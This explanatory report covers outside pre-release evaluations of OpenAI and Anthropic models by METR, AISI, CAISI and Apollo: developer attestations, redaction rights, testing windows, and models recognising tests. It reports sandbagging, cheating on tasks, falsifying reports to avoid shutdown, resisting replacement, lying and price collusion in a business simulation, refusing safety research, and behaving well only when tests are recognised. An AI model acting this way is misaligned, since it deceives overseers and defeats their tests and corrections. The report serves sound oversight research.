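OpenAI answered questions about GPT-5's expected capabilities, training pressures, elicitation and affordances. METR later published summaries of OpenAI's answers on the same subjects for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those summaries and the Anthropic checklist supply the detail for the attested premises below. These premises support the conclusion that OpenAI's next models would be unlikely to automate AI research or replicate on their own if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3.

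| Premise | Basis | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 completes software tasks of about 2 h 17 min half the time | Measured by METR | The estimate of every later model starts from the wrong place |
| GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose | Read in reasoning traces by METR | The measured time horizon may be far too short |
| OpenAI's training did not push the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Attested by OpenAI | A clean chain of thought no longer counts against sandbagging, so the measured horizon loses its main protection |
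| OpenAI shared every tool and technique known to improve performance drastically | Attested by OpenAI | The horizon is too short for the model as OpenAI can run it, and the conclusion survives only if the gap is modest |
| The model has no surprising affordances that METR has not heard about | Attested by OpenAI | METR tested a less capable system than the real one, and its trend may not apply |
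| OpenAI knows of nothing that contradicts METR's results, which fit the growth in computing power | Attested by OpenAI | METR loses its main check against the developer's own evidence, and the conclusion depends on what that evidence is |
| Either danger requires a much longer horizon than GPT-5's | Judged by METR from experience with earlier systems | The conclusion fails even if everything else is true |

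Some false answers would do more damage than others, and one about elicitation would probably not change METR's conclusion. A few months later, METR wrote that even a 20-hour horizon would be below what either danger requires. GPT-5's horizon was about one and a half times o3's, and another increase of that size would bring it to about three and a half hours. A tool that OpenAI had failed to mention would then have to multiply the horizon by almost six to reach 20 hours. The largest correction METR tried on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max roughly doubled that model's estimated horizon.

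A false answer from OpenAI about training could hide any amount of a model's ability, because a model that underperforms on purpose can get any score below its real ability. Such a model could also fail the other tests METR had results from. No model can fake a forecast based on the growth in computing power, but METR got that figure from OpenAI too.

### The right to approve the text

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this in a "note on independence" with its GPT-5 report and again with its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. In the later note, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended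 only on access the public now had.

OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The right to block covered most of what was new in the work, because the argument about risk needed the chain of thought and the checklist. METR could measure and publish a time horizon without permission once OpenAI had released GPT-5.

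Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. But the removals made the conclusion harder for others to check, because outsiders cannot reproduce the checklist or the reasoning extracts. A reader who doubted OpenAI's answer about training could not see exactly what METR had asked.

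METR also restricts what its staff may say outside its reports. Its rules, as described in February 2026, let only the researchers on an evaluation see an unreleased model's outputs, require an animal codename for the model, and tell staff not to comment on companies based on non-public information. These rules make companies more willing to share secrets. They also mean that an employee who learned something worrying could not hint at it in public, so readers would learn of it mainly through the approved report. METR (2026) disclosed that it was still working under the same approval clause when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

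### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's next evaluation for OpenAI took two weeks in November 2025 and covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long coding tasks. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November, sent the checklist the next day and received another checkpoint on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most important questions on 10 November, and a day later told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR reran them and gave OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November.

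METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate is about 18% longer than GPT-5's, a small difference compared with the width of the interval. But METR attributed much of the uncertainty to its choice of tasks, which affects both models alike, so it could compare the models more confidently than it could estimate either horizon. For example, dropping seven faulty tasks lengthened both horizons by about 28%. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so its later figures are not directly comparable with these.

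METR had already concluded that incremental steps beyond GPT-5 posed little risk through AI research or rogue replication. It now argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such a step. OpenAI similarly judged that the model did not reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

This reasoning saves work, but it carries over every weakness of the GPT-5 argument, including its reliance on OpenAI's earlier answers. If OpenAI had been wrong about how it trained GPT-5, showing that the new model was only slightly better would not correct the error. One of the November assurances was about GPT-5 itself. According to METR's summary, OpenAI had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning traces were less monitorable than METR would assume.

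A model whose time horizon was one and a half times its predecessor's could still count as incremental, and five such steps from 2 hours 42 minutes would pass 20 hours. METR conceded that defining incremental development by its results was somewhat circular, and added a forecast by date. It estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, allowed for the possibility that similar models had existed inside the company 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation stayed below 20 hours, unless OpenAI made an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or greatly increased its computing power. OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure, so readers cannot fully reconstruct the reasoning.

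The forecast depends on how METR handled cheating and faulty tasks. Its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for cheating, and staff confirmed 14, which METR scored as failures. Had it counted those 14 as successes, the horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes. If the forecast rose in the same proportion, the worst case for April would be about 19 hours, just under the 20 that METR had called safe. Dropping the seven faulty tasks as well would have lengthened the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, which METR wrote was still far from concerning. Scaled in the same way, the worst case would be about 26 hours, above the 20 that METR had called safe.

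METR also had its own evidence that high scores on coding tests overstate practical usefulness. In a randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR therefore treated its time horizons as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice.

METR's evidence against sandbagging was thinner. It examined 81 transcripts with a visible chain of thought and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. Only 31 of them came from its AI research tasks, and 11 of those were from the early checkpoint. If the runs were independent, finding no sign of sandbagging in 31 would still be compatible with a rate of about 9%, or about 12% after allowing for a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR said that its evidence was weak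 and that it was less confident than it would have liked.

Much therefore depended on OpenAI's assurances, including that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had not put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were all true.

METR had considered whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but it left this risk out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because a convincing answer might need much deeper cooperation with the developer. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals, using information requested from the company. It had just tried a version of this deeper cooperation with Anthropic.

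### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work or other people's in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report in October as practice for possible future duties under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous abilities. METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, drawing on time horizons it had already measured, but did not run new tests for the review.

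Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft on 20 August, along with a version showing the planned redactions. METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel and was allowed to talk to Apollo Research about the early Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo had advised Anthropic not to release.

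METR did more to check Anthropic's checklist answers than it had OpenAI's. After reading the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to look for discrepancies. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. One employee is a small sample, and most of the people who can confirm how a company trained a model work on that model. But a company has more reason to answer carefully if it knows its staff may be asked the same questions.

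The written follow-ups produced the clearest result. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details to support this answer, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. OpenAI had made the same kind of statement about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a false statement of this kind would do the most damage to METR's argument.

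The correction weakened Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that training might have taught the model not to put misaligned thoughts into words, and that it could then act on them with little sign. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. It could not directly verify some of the evidence, including Anthropic's estimate of how much the effective computing power behind Opus 4 had grown, which supported Anthropic's case that the model was not a dramatic leap.

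Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how model generations differ, and the state of internal research. METR assessed their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between commercial interest and openness, and whether they affected any point of disagreement. It found the redactions small, marked in the text and justified on balance. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted material on differences in ability between models, and Anthropic added a description of it to the public version.

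Anthropic also revised its argument. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes and agreed to link to the review. METR published its questions without Anthropic's answers, which it did not have permission to share, so readers know what Anthropic said only where the review describes an answer.

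### The Claude Opus 4.6 review

METR repeated the exercise in early 2026, when Anthropic wrote a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said its technical staff in general could read the unredacted text, which gave them a chance to spot errors. METR received the report on 11 February and asked more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on 12 March and recommended the review of the original report.

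METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had more objections this time. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do the work of an AI researcher was a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none of them said that the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It recommended tests that could set an upper bound on the model's abilities, and believed such tests were still feasible.

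METR also doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests could detect hidden goals, because the model may recognise artificial scenarios. It had found misbehavior that the tests missed. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and 5 by its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although it used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests.

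METR said it would have been less confident without evidence from outside the report: by the time it finished its review, the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator judging a model before release would not have this evidence. Weeks without visible harm are also weak evidence about a model that might wait for a rare opportunity to cause it.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. METR downgraded its concern that some training environments might reward a model for seeking power after Anthropic shared more results from its scan of them. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on hidden side tasks. The model had probably scored lower than reported, which mildly reassured METR about the model, but the problems made METR think it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected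 faults. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review.

METR judged all five redactions in the report appropriate, though it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside. It did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other facts it had shared privately. METR reworded one minor issue because of the publication review, and said that no major conclusion depended on what it removed. Anthropic also held a general right to veto METR's review, and METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. Later that spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) again questioned survey evidence.

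A developer can answer an evaluator's questions about its training honestly and still be wrong. One fault in the training of Opus 4.6 did not come to light during the review. Anthropic later reported, in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the training signal in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller error in Opus 4.6. OpenAI also found that graders in some training of its recent models had been able to read the chain of thought, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

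The nonprofit Redwood Research noted in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic's risk reports do not rely much on the chain of thought, which limits the damage to their conclusions. It estimated that checking 100 random samples of what the training signal could see would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 of them include none is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have missed it about 99% of the time.

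## September 2025 to February 2026: one-week tests of models that may know they are being tested

While METR was sending developers written questions, AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research kept testing models directly, usually for a week or less. The evaluators found little serious misbehavior in three Anthropic releases (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026). But they grew less sure what that meant, because the models could often tell they were being tested.

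### Why evaluation awareness weakens a clean result

A test for scheming or sabotage gives a model a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. The company in the scenario is fictional, and the evaluator has usually made the opportunity obvious. If the model behaves well because it recognizes the test, the result is poor evidence of what it would do in real use.

To measure this awareness, evaluators count how often a model remarks, unprompted, that it seems to be in a test, which they call verbalised awareness. They also ask the model directly to tell test conversations from real ones. A model can get better at telling them apart while remarking less often that it seems to be in a test.

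If an evaluator sees no misbehavior in 100 runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehavior is about 3%. But if the model wrote in 58 of those runs that it was in a test, and only the other 42 count as evidence, the bound rises to about 7%. Even that is too low if the model suspected a test in some of the 42 runs without writing so.

Apollo Research had already encountered the problem in GPT-5, which it tested for OpenAI before the August 2025 release. According to *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of runs, averaged over 24 test environments, compared with 5.12% for o3. In one environment, the model had to report measurements to an auditor, knowing that an honest report could get its organisation shut down. GPT-5 falsified the figures in 3% of runs when Apollo gave it a mildly worded goal, and in 21% when Apollo told it that nothing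 else mattered. A helpful-only version falsified them in 93% of runs with the mildly worded goal, and acted deceptively in 28.36% of runs averaged over all environments. Safety training had apparently suppressed most of the deception. Apollo could see this only because it had access to both versions.

GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of runs, and in 14% it recognised that the test was about alignment or honesty. Apollo reported in OpenAI's system card that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in runs where it showed awareness, which suggested that the model was behaving well because it knew about the test. Apollo later repeated the analysis with better grading prompts and a stricter definition of deception in one environment. The correlation across all 3,110 runs was tiny (r = −0.051) and came from differences between environments. Most environments showed no significant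 relationship, and in one, aware runs were more likely to include covert actions. Apollo withdrew its claim that the correlation was clear evidence that awareness improved the model's behaviour, though it still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

The stricter definition cut the deception rate in that environment from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments count equally, this lowered the overall average by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly the size of the final average. Apollo made the correction after the system card was published, too late to affect the release.

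### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and released the model on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo also had less than a week. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that both had sent it their initial findings "on fairly short notice".

AISI tested how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it discovers or is told that it will be replaced. Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve its current state about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. When it resisted, it usually gave reasons other than self-preservation, such as security concerns or doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate, and it often admitted a possible conflict of interest. AISI used an automated judge to classify the behavior and built its scenarios partly on Anthropic's own testing tool and published scenarios.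 This is a sensible way to save time in a one-week test, but an evaluator who uses the developer's tools may miss the same problems the developer missed. AISI warned that the rates were useful only for comparing models and did not indicate how often the behavior would occur in normal use.

Apollo found no strategic deception in its runs of Sonnet 4.5, while other models were deceptive in up to 12% of runs on some tasks. Sonnet 4.5 schemed only rarely, when strongly prompted to pursue a goal that rewarded scheming, and unlike the early Opus 4 snapshot, it never escalated on its own initiative. It did underperform on purpose when clues in the prompt suggested that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability being tested.

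Both evaluators found that the model often recognised their tests. It remarked on being tested in 16.6% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of runs, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested, and Apollo could not rule out that this awareness was partly responsible for the low deception rates.

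Anthropic saw the same thing in its own tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the company's admission that the model would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, but argued that its evidence of safety still held because the model had behaved much the same in training, in tests and in pilot use inside and outside the company. It added that the tests that made the model suspicious were mostly ones a human reader would also have found odd, and that many less obvious tests had not made it suspicious.

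These arguments are reasonable for everyday behavior but weaker for rare, serious misbehavior, because ordinary pilot use seldom gives a model a tempting opportunity. Two months later, Anthropic also indicated that it had trained Sonnet 4.5 on some prompts resembling "honeypots", scenarios that offer a model a chance to do something terrible. Sonnet 4.5 had acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 prompts from Anthropic's own set of such scenarios. That low rate could mean that the model had learned to be honest or that it had learned to recognize these tests.

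Anthropic added that it found no significant differences between the shared snapshots and the released model in the behaviors the evaluators studied. Neither evaluator reported checking this.

### Claude Opus 4.5

AISI had eight days to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November 2025. Anthropic released the model on 24 November, which left the company only a few days to act on anything AISI found. This time AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as an assistant inside an AI company. It found no sabotage by Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, although both often refused safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. Those runs added little evidence, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

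AISI had improved its scenarios since September. It built its own scaffold on top of Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. When the tasks were harmless, models struggled to tell records of its tests from records of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The early snapshot was about half as likely as Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it might be in a test, but was slightly better at recognising tests when asked.

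AISI described its findings as "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage safety research. It cautioned that it had tried few scenarios, that evaluation awareness complicated the results, and that it had not tested other routes to harm. Anthropic wrote that the released model showed no significant change in sabotage-related behavior, so it expected AISI to find no sabotage in that model either.

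The released Opus 4.5 differed from AISI's snapshot in its awareness of being tested. Anthropic had removed training material that it suspected of teaching Sonnet 4.5 to spot tests, and at first this seemed to work. As training continued, though, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested more often again, and ended up at about Sonnet 4.5's level. AISI's later figures fit this account. In November, its snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but in its tests for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost level.

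| How often the model remarked, unprompted, that it seemed to be in a test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, for Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 58% | – | – |
| AISI, for Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
| AISI, for Opus 4.5, without reasoning | – | 26.5% | 12.7% | – |
| AISI, for Opus 4.5, with reasoning | – | 36.3% | 17.1% | – |
| AISI, for Opus 4.6 | – | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

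Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 11.4% to 58% across these tests. Much of this variation must come from differences in the scenarios and in how evaluators counted, so only comparisons within a row are very informative.

CAISI had Opus 4.5 for one week and spent at least two or three of those days red-teaming it on biology. It assessed whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and come up with new ideas for biological threats. Anthropic described this work in the card but did not report CAISI's results. It wrote only that outside red-teaming as a whole had shown "some increase in risk", too little to require additional protections.

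In April 2026, UK AISI published its methods in more detail. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the early Opus 4.5 snapshot, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. In a post on the same work, UK AISI called tests for misalignment "still nascent". It explained that they have to establish what a model will do when it gets the chance, which is much harder than establishing what it can do.

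### Claude Opus 4.6

AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6 lasted three working days. AISI again tested an early snapshot for sabotage of safety research and found none. The model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5, so in a larger share of its runs without sabotage, it did the work and could have sabotaged it.

AISI listed more limitations than before, including that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, only when it was confident it would not be caught, or only in response to a particular trigger. But AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. For the two earlier cards, readers had only Anthropic's statement on this point.

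Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5, 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Given a single test conversation, it recognised it as one 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% and 12.5% for the older models. The single-conversation figure is harder to interpret because AISI's summary leaves out how often each model mistook real conversations for tests. A model that called every conversation a test would also score well on that measure, though not on the paired one.

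Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own analysis, writing that Opus 4.6 is good at distinguishing tests from real use but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. He predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less, partly because it would be too obvious to need working out. If so, evaluators who count such remarks in the chain of thought would find fewer of them even as models recognised more tests.

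CAISI had a one-week window, according to miclchen, and worked on biological and cyber risks. Andon Labs, another outside evaluator, found misbehavior it wasn't testing for when it ran Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business that measures how much money an agent can make. The model achieved the best result so far, but Andon reported more concerning behavior than in earlier models, including price collusion, lying to suppliers and lying to customers about refunds. AISI and Andon tested different things, so their findings do not contradict each other. A model may also cheat more readily when it believes it is in a game, in which case awareness would make it look worse than it is.

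Anthropic disclosed that its staff, also working "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. A misaligned model could in principle have used this work to influence its results. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model, though that finding presumably rested in part on the same evaluations.

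### Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access, and miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated its testing time was shorter. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment but high levels of verbalised awareness of being tested. It concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments". It expected these to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. The statement in the system card, which Apollo co-wrote, ends by saying that readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

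The statement does not name the experiments, but Apollo's other work suggests what they might have been. After testing GPT-5, Apollo had written that it wanted to measure the effect of awareness of being tested directly. One way was to compare versions of a scenario that are more or less obviously a test, which would require Apollo to write new scenarios and check that the model found them convincing. The other was to insert or remove the thought that it is being tested from the model's reasoning, which would require Anthropic to let Apollo edit that reasoning partway through a run. Either would be hard to fit into less than two weeks along with the ordinary tests.

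Apollo's observation seems to conflict with AISI's 2.3%, since both counted remarks by early versions of the same model. The most likely explanation is that their scenarios differed. AISI had spent months making its coding tasks resemble real work, while Apollo has often used scenarios with a strong goal and an obvious conflict. If this is right, Apollo's difficulty came partly from its own test suite, and a longer window would have given it time to build a better one.

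Readers learned from the published refusal that a specialist had examined the model and could not reach a conclusion, and that at least one evaluator thought its usual tests no longer worked on this model. They also learned when Apollo got its checkpoints. After that statement, no one could count "no egregious misalignment" as a pass. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) records that a few days after the release, Anthropic listed external testing among its evidence that the model had no dangerous hidden goals. Readers who had also seen the refusal could tell that Apollo's work did not support that claim.

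The card for Opus 4.5 has sections on AISI and CAISI but none on Apollo. Readers cannot tell whether Apollo had no access, had no time, or tested the model and chose not to report.

A critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* that Anthropic had buried the missing assessment as a "procedural footnote" when it should have been a "flashing alarm". That is a little unfair, since Apollo's statement has its own section in the card. But the card's abstract does not mention it, and Anthropic released the model on schedule without the assessment. Apollo had no power to delay the release, so it could only provide an assessment it did not believe in or provide none.

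### The case for white-box access

Three months later, Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, set out what they thought evaluators needed in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The paper starts from the point that a model's chain of thought reveals only the awareness of being tested that the model puts into words. Anthropic had looked for unverbalised awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview, using probes trained on its activations and a tool that translates activations into text. It found unverbalised awareness in 6.5% of cases and verbalised awareness in 0.8%, so an evaluator with only the text would have missed most of it.

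Apollo's best evidence that awareness changes behavior came from a joint project with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed o3's reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from a different baseline, 24.5%, to 18.6%. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations Apollo had examined in GPT-5, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and watched the effect. They did this by editing the model's written reasoning, which requires less than full access to its internals.

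Going further, Apollo asked for access to activations and for "steerable endpoints", versions of the model that let an evaluator turn down its sense of being in a test. Anthropic had built such versions for its own use. To do this, its researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts stating that it was in an evaluation and on prompts stating that it was not. The difference between the two gave a direction, v, that roughly represents "this is a test". They then ran the model while subtracting some of that direction from the activations h in its middle layer:

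h′ = h − 0.25 · n · v

where v has length 1 and n is the average size of the activations in that layer. Anthropic found that 0.25 was roughly the most it could subtract before the model's output became strange. If the steered model misbehaves more, its earlier good behavior probably depended in part on recognising the test.

Apollo recommended, first, that evaluators get at least the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. Second, where a company uses steering in its own safety tests, outsiders should get an equivalent. Third, they should have the same access as the company's internal evaluators unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo has an interest in this because it is paid for such work, but the third recommendation is hard to object to in principle. A developer that needed steering to trust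 its own results can hardly expect an outsider to reach a sound conclusion without it.

The practical objections concern secrecy and staff time. Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities, or learn how to get past its classifiers. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Setting up safeguards against these risks takes skilled staff whom the developer may not be able to spare. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the risks with methods familiar from other industries: temporary accounts, logs of evaluators' activity, supervised rooms and a dedicated liaison. An evaluator can also run white-box methods through a controlled interface without holding the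 model's weights. Some of the more ambitious tools are still awkward to use. For example, secure enclaves, which let outsiders compute on data they cannot see, require all parties to be online at once.

A more serious doubt is whether the methods work well enough. On Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that suppressing awareness moderately increased misbehavior. On Opus 4.5 the increase was only slight, and suppressing randomly chosen features had a similar though weaker effect, so some of the change came from disturbing the model at all, not from reducing its awareness. In the blackmail scenario, a few awareness directions raised misbehavior slightly while random ones did not, but two similar scenarios showed no change. Some directions even made the model behave better. On a biology benchmark, steering against awareness and refusal made no significant difference, which is mild evidence that the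 model was not hiding its knowledge there.

Anthropic inferred from these results that awareness influenced Opus 4.5 less than it had influenced Sonnet 4.5, but cautioned that the two sets of experiments were not directly comparable. The results could also mean that the directions captured only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so a steered model might still have been aware. Nobody has an independent way to check for awareness that a model does not express in writing, and the 6.5% for Mythos Preview depends on the same kind of tool. White-box methods can therefore reveal that good behavior depends on awareness, as they did for Sonnet 4.5, but finding no change in behavior does not show that the behavior is genuine.

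Almost all of this evidence came from Anthropic's work on its own models. An outside evaluator with the same tools could have chosen different steering directions, added stricter controls and decided for itself which results to report. It would also have needed much longer than the few days Apollo had with Opus 4.6, because each steering experiment needs its own controls and a new run of the test suite.

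## How the reported testing windows compare with recommended minimums

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, both date from 2025 and recommend 20 working days, or four weeks, for testing a frontier model. Apollo Research, which declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, had that model for eight working days at most.

### Where the 20 days come from

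The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, the day OpenAI gave METR its first checkpoint of GPT-5. Independent experts drafted it to explain how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafting chairs wrote in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they expected these duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

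Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what a company must give the teams that test its model, including enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyze the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most cases. This clause covers the company's own testers, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outside evaluators.

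The wording leaves a company some room to give less time. Because the 20 days are an example, a company can argue that a familiar method needs fewer. The text also describes time for the work without saying that the evaluator must have the model throughout, so a company could count the weeks an evaluator spent preparing on an older model. That reading is unconvincing, since nobody can debug a test against a model they don't have, and Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a minimum period of access.

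Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluation of each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed or that was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the older model on quick benchmarks, though the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. New flagship models usually score higher than their predecessors, so the exception should cover few of them. But the company decides which gains are minor, and that can be debatable, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose estimated time horizon was about 18% longer than GPT-5's.

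The second exception is for a company that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot find a qualified evaluator. It may then go ahead, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that held such a call and then allowed 20 days for testing would have to start at least eight weeks before release, and earlier still to leave time for the contract.

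The Code is voluntary. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the main reason to sign is that EU regulators presume a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal risk. Companies may also prove compliance in other ways. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A company that gave an evaluator five days to test a model during that year therefore faced no penalty at the time. The Commission has drafted rules for its own inspections that go much further, covering model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company gives its own staff (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

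AEF-1 is narrower on this point. As quoted by miclchen, it says that 20 business days "are often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially novel. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) notes that the standard applies to outside evaluations of developers' systems. AEF-1 also requires enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested, and it recommends sharing system prompts, internal results and known vulnerabilities. It has no legal force, so it applies only where a company and an evaluator agree to follow it.

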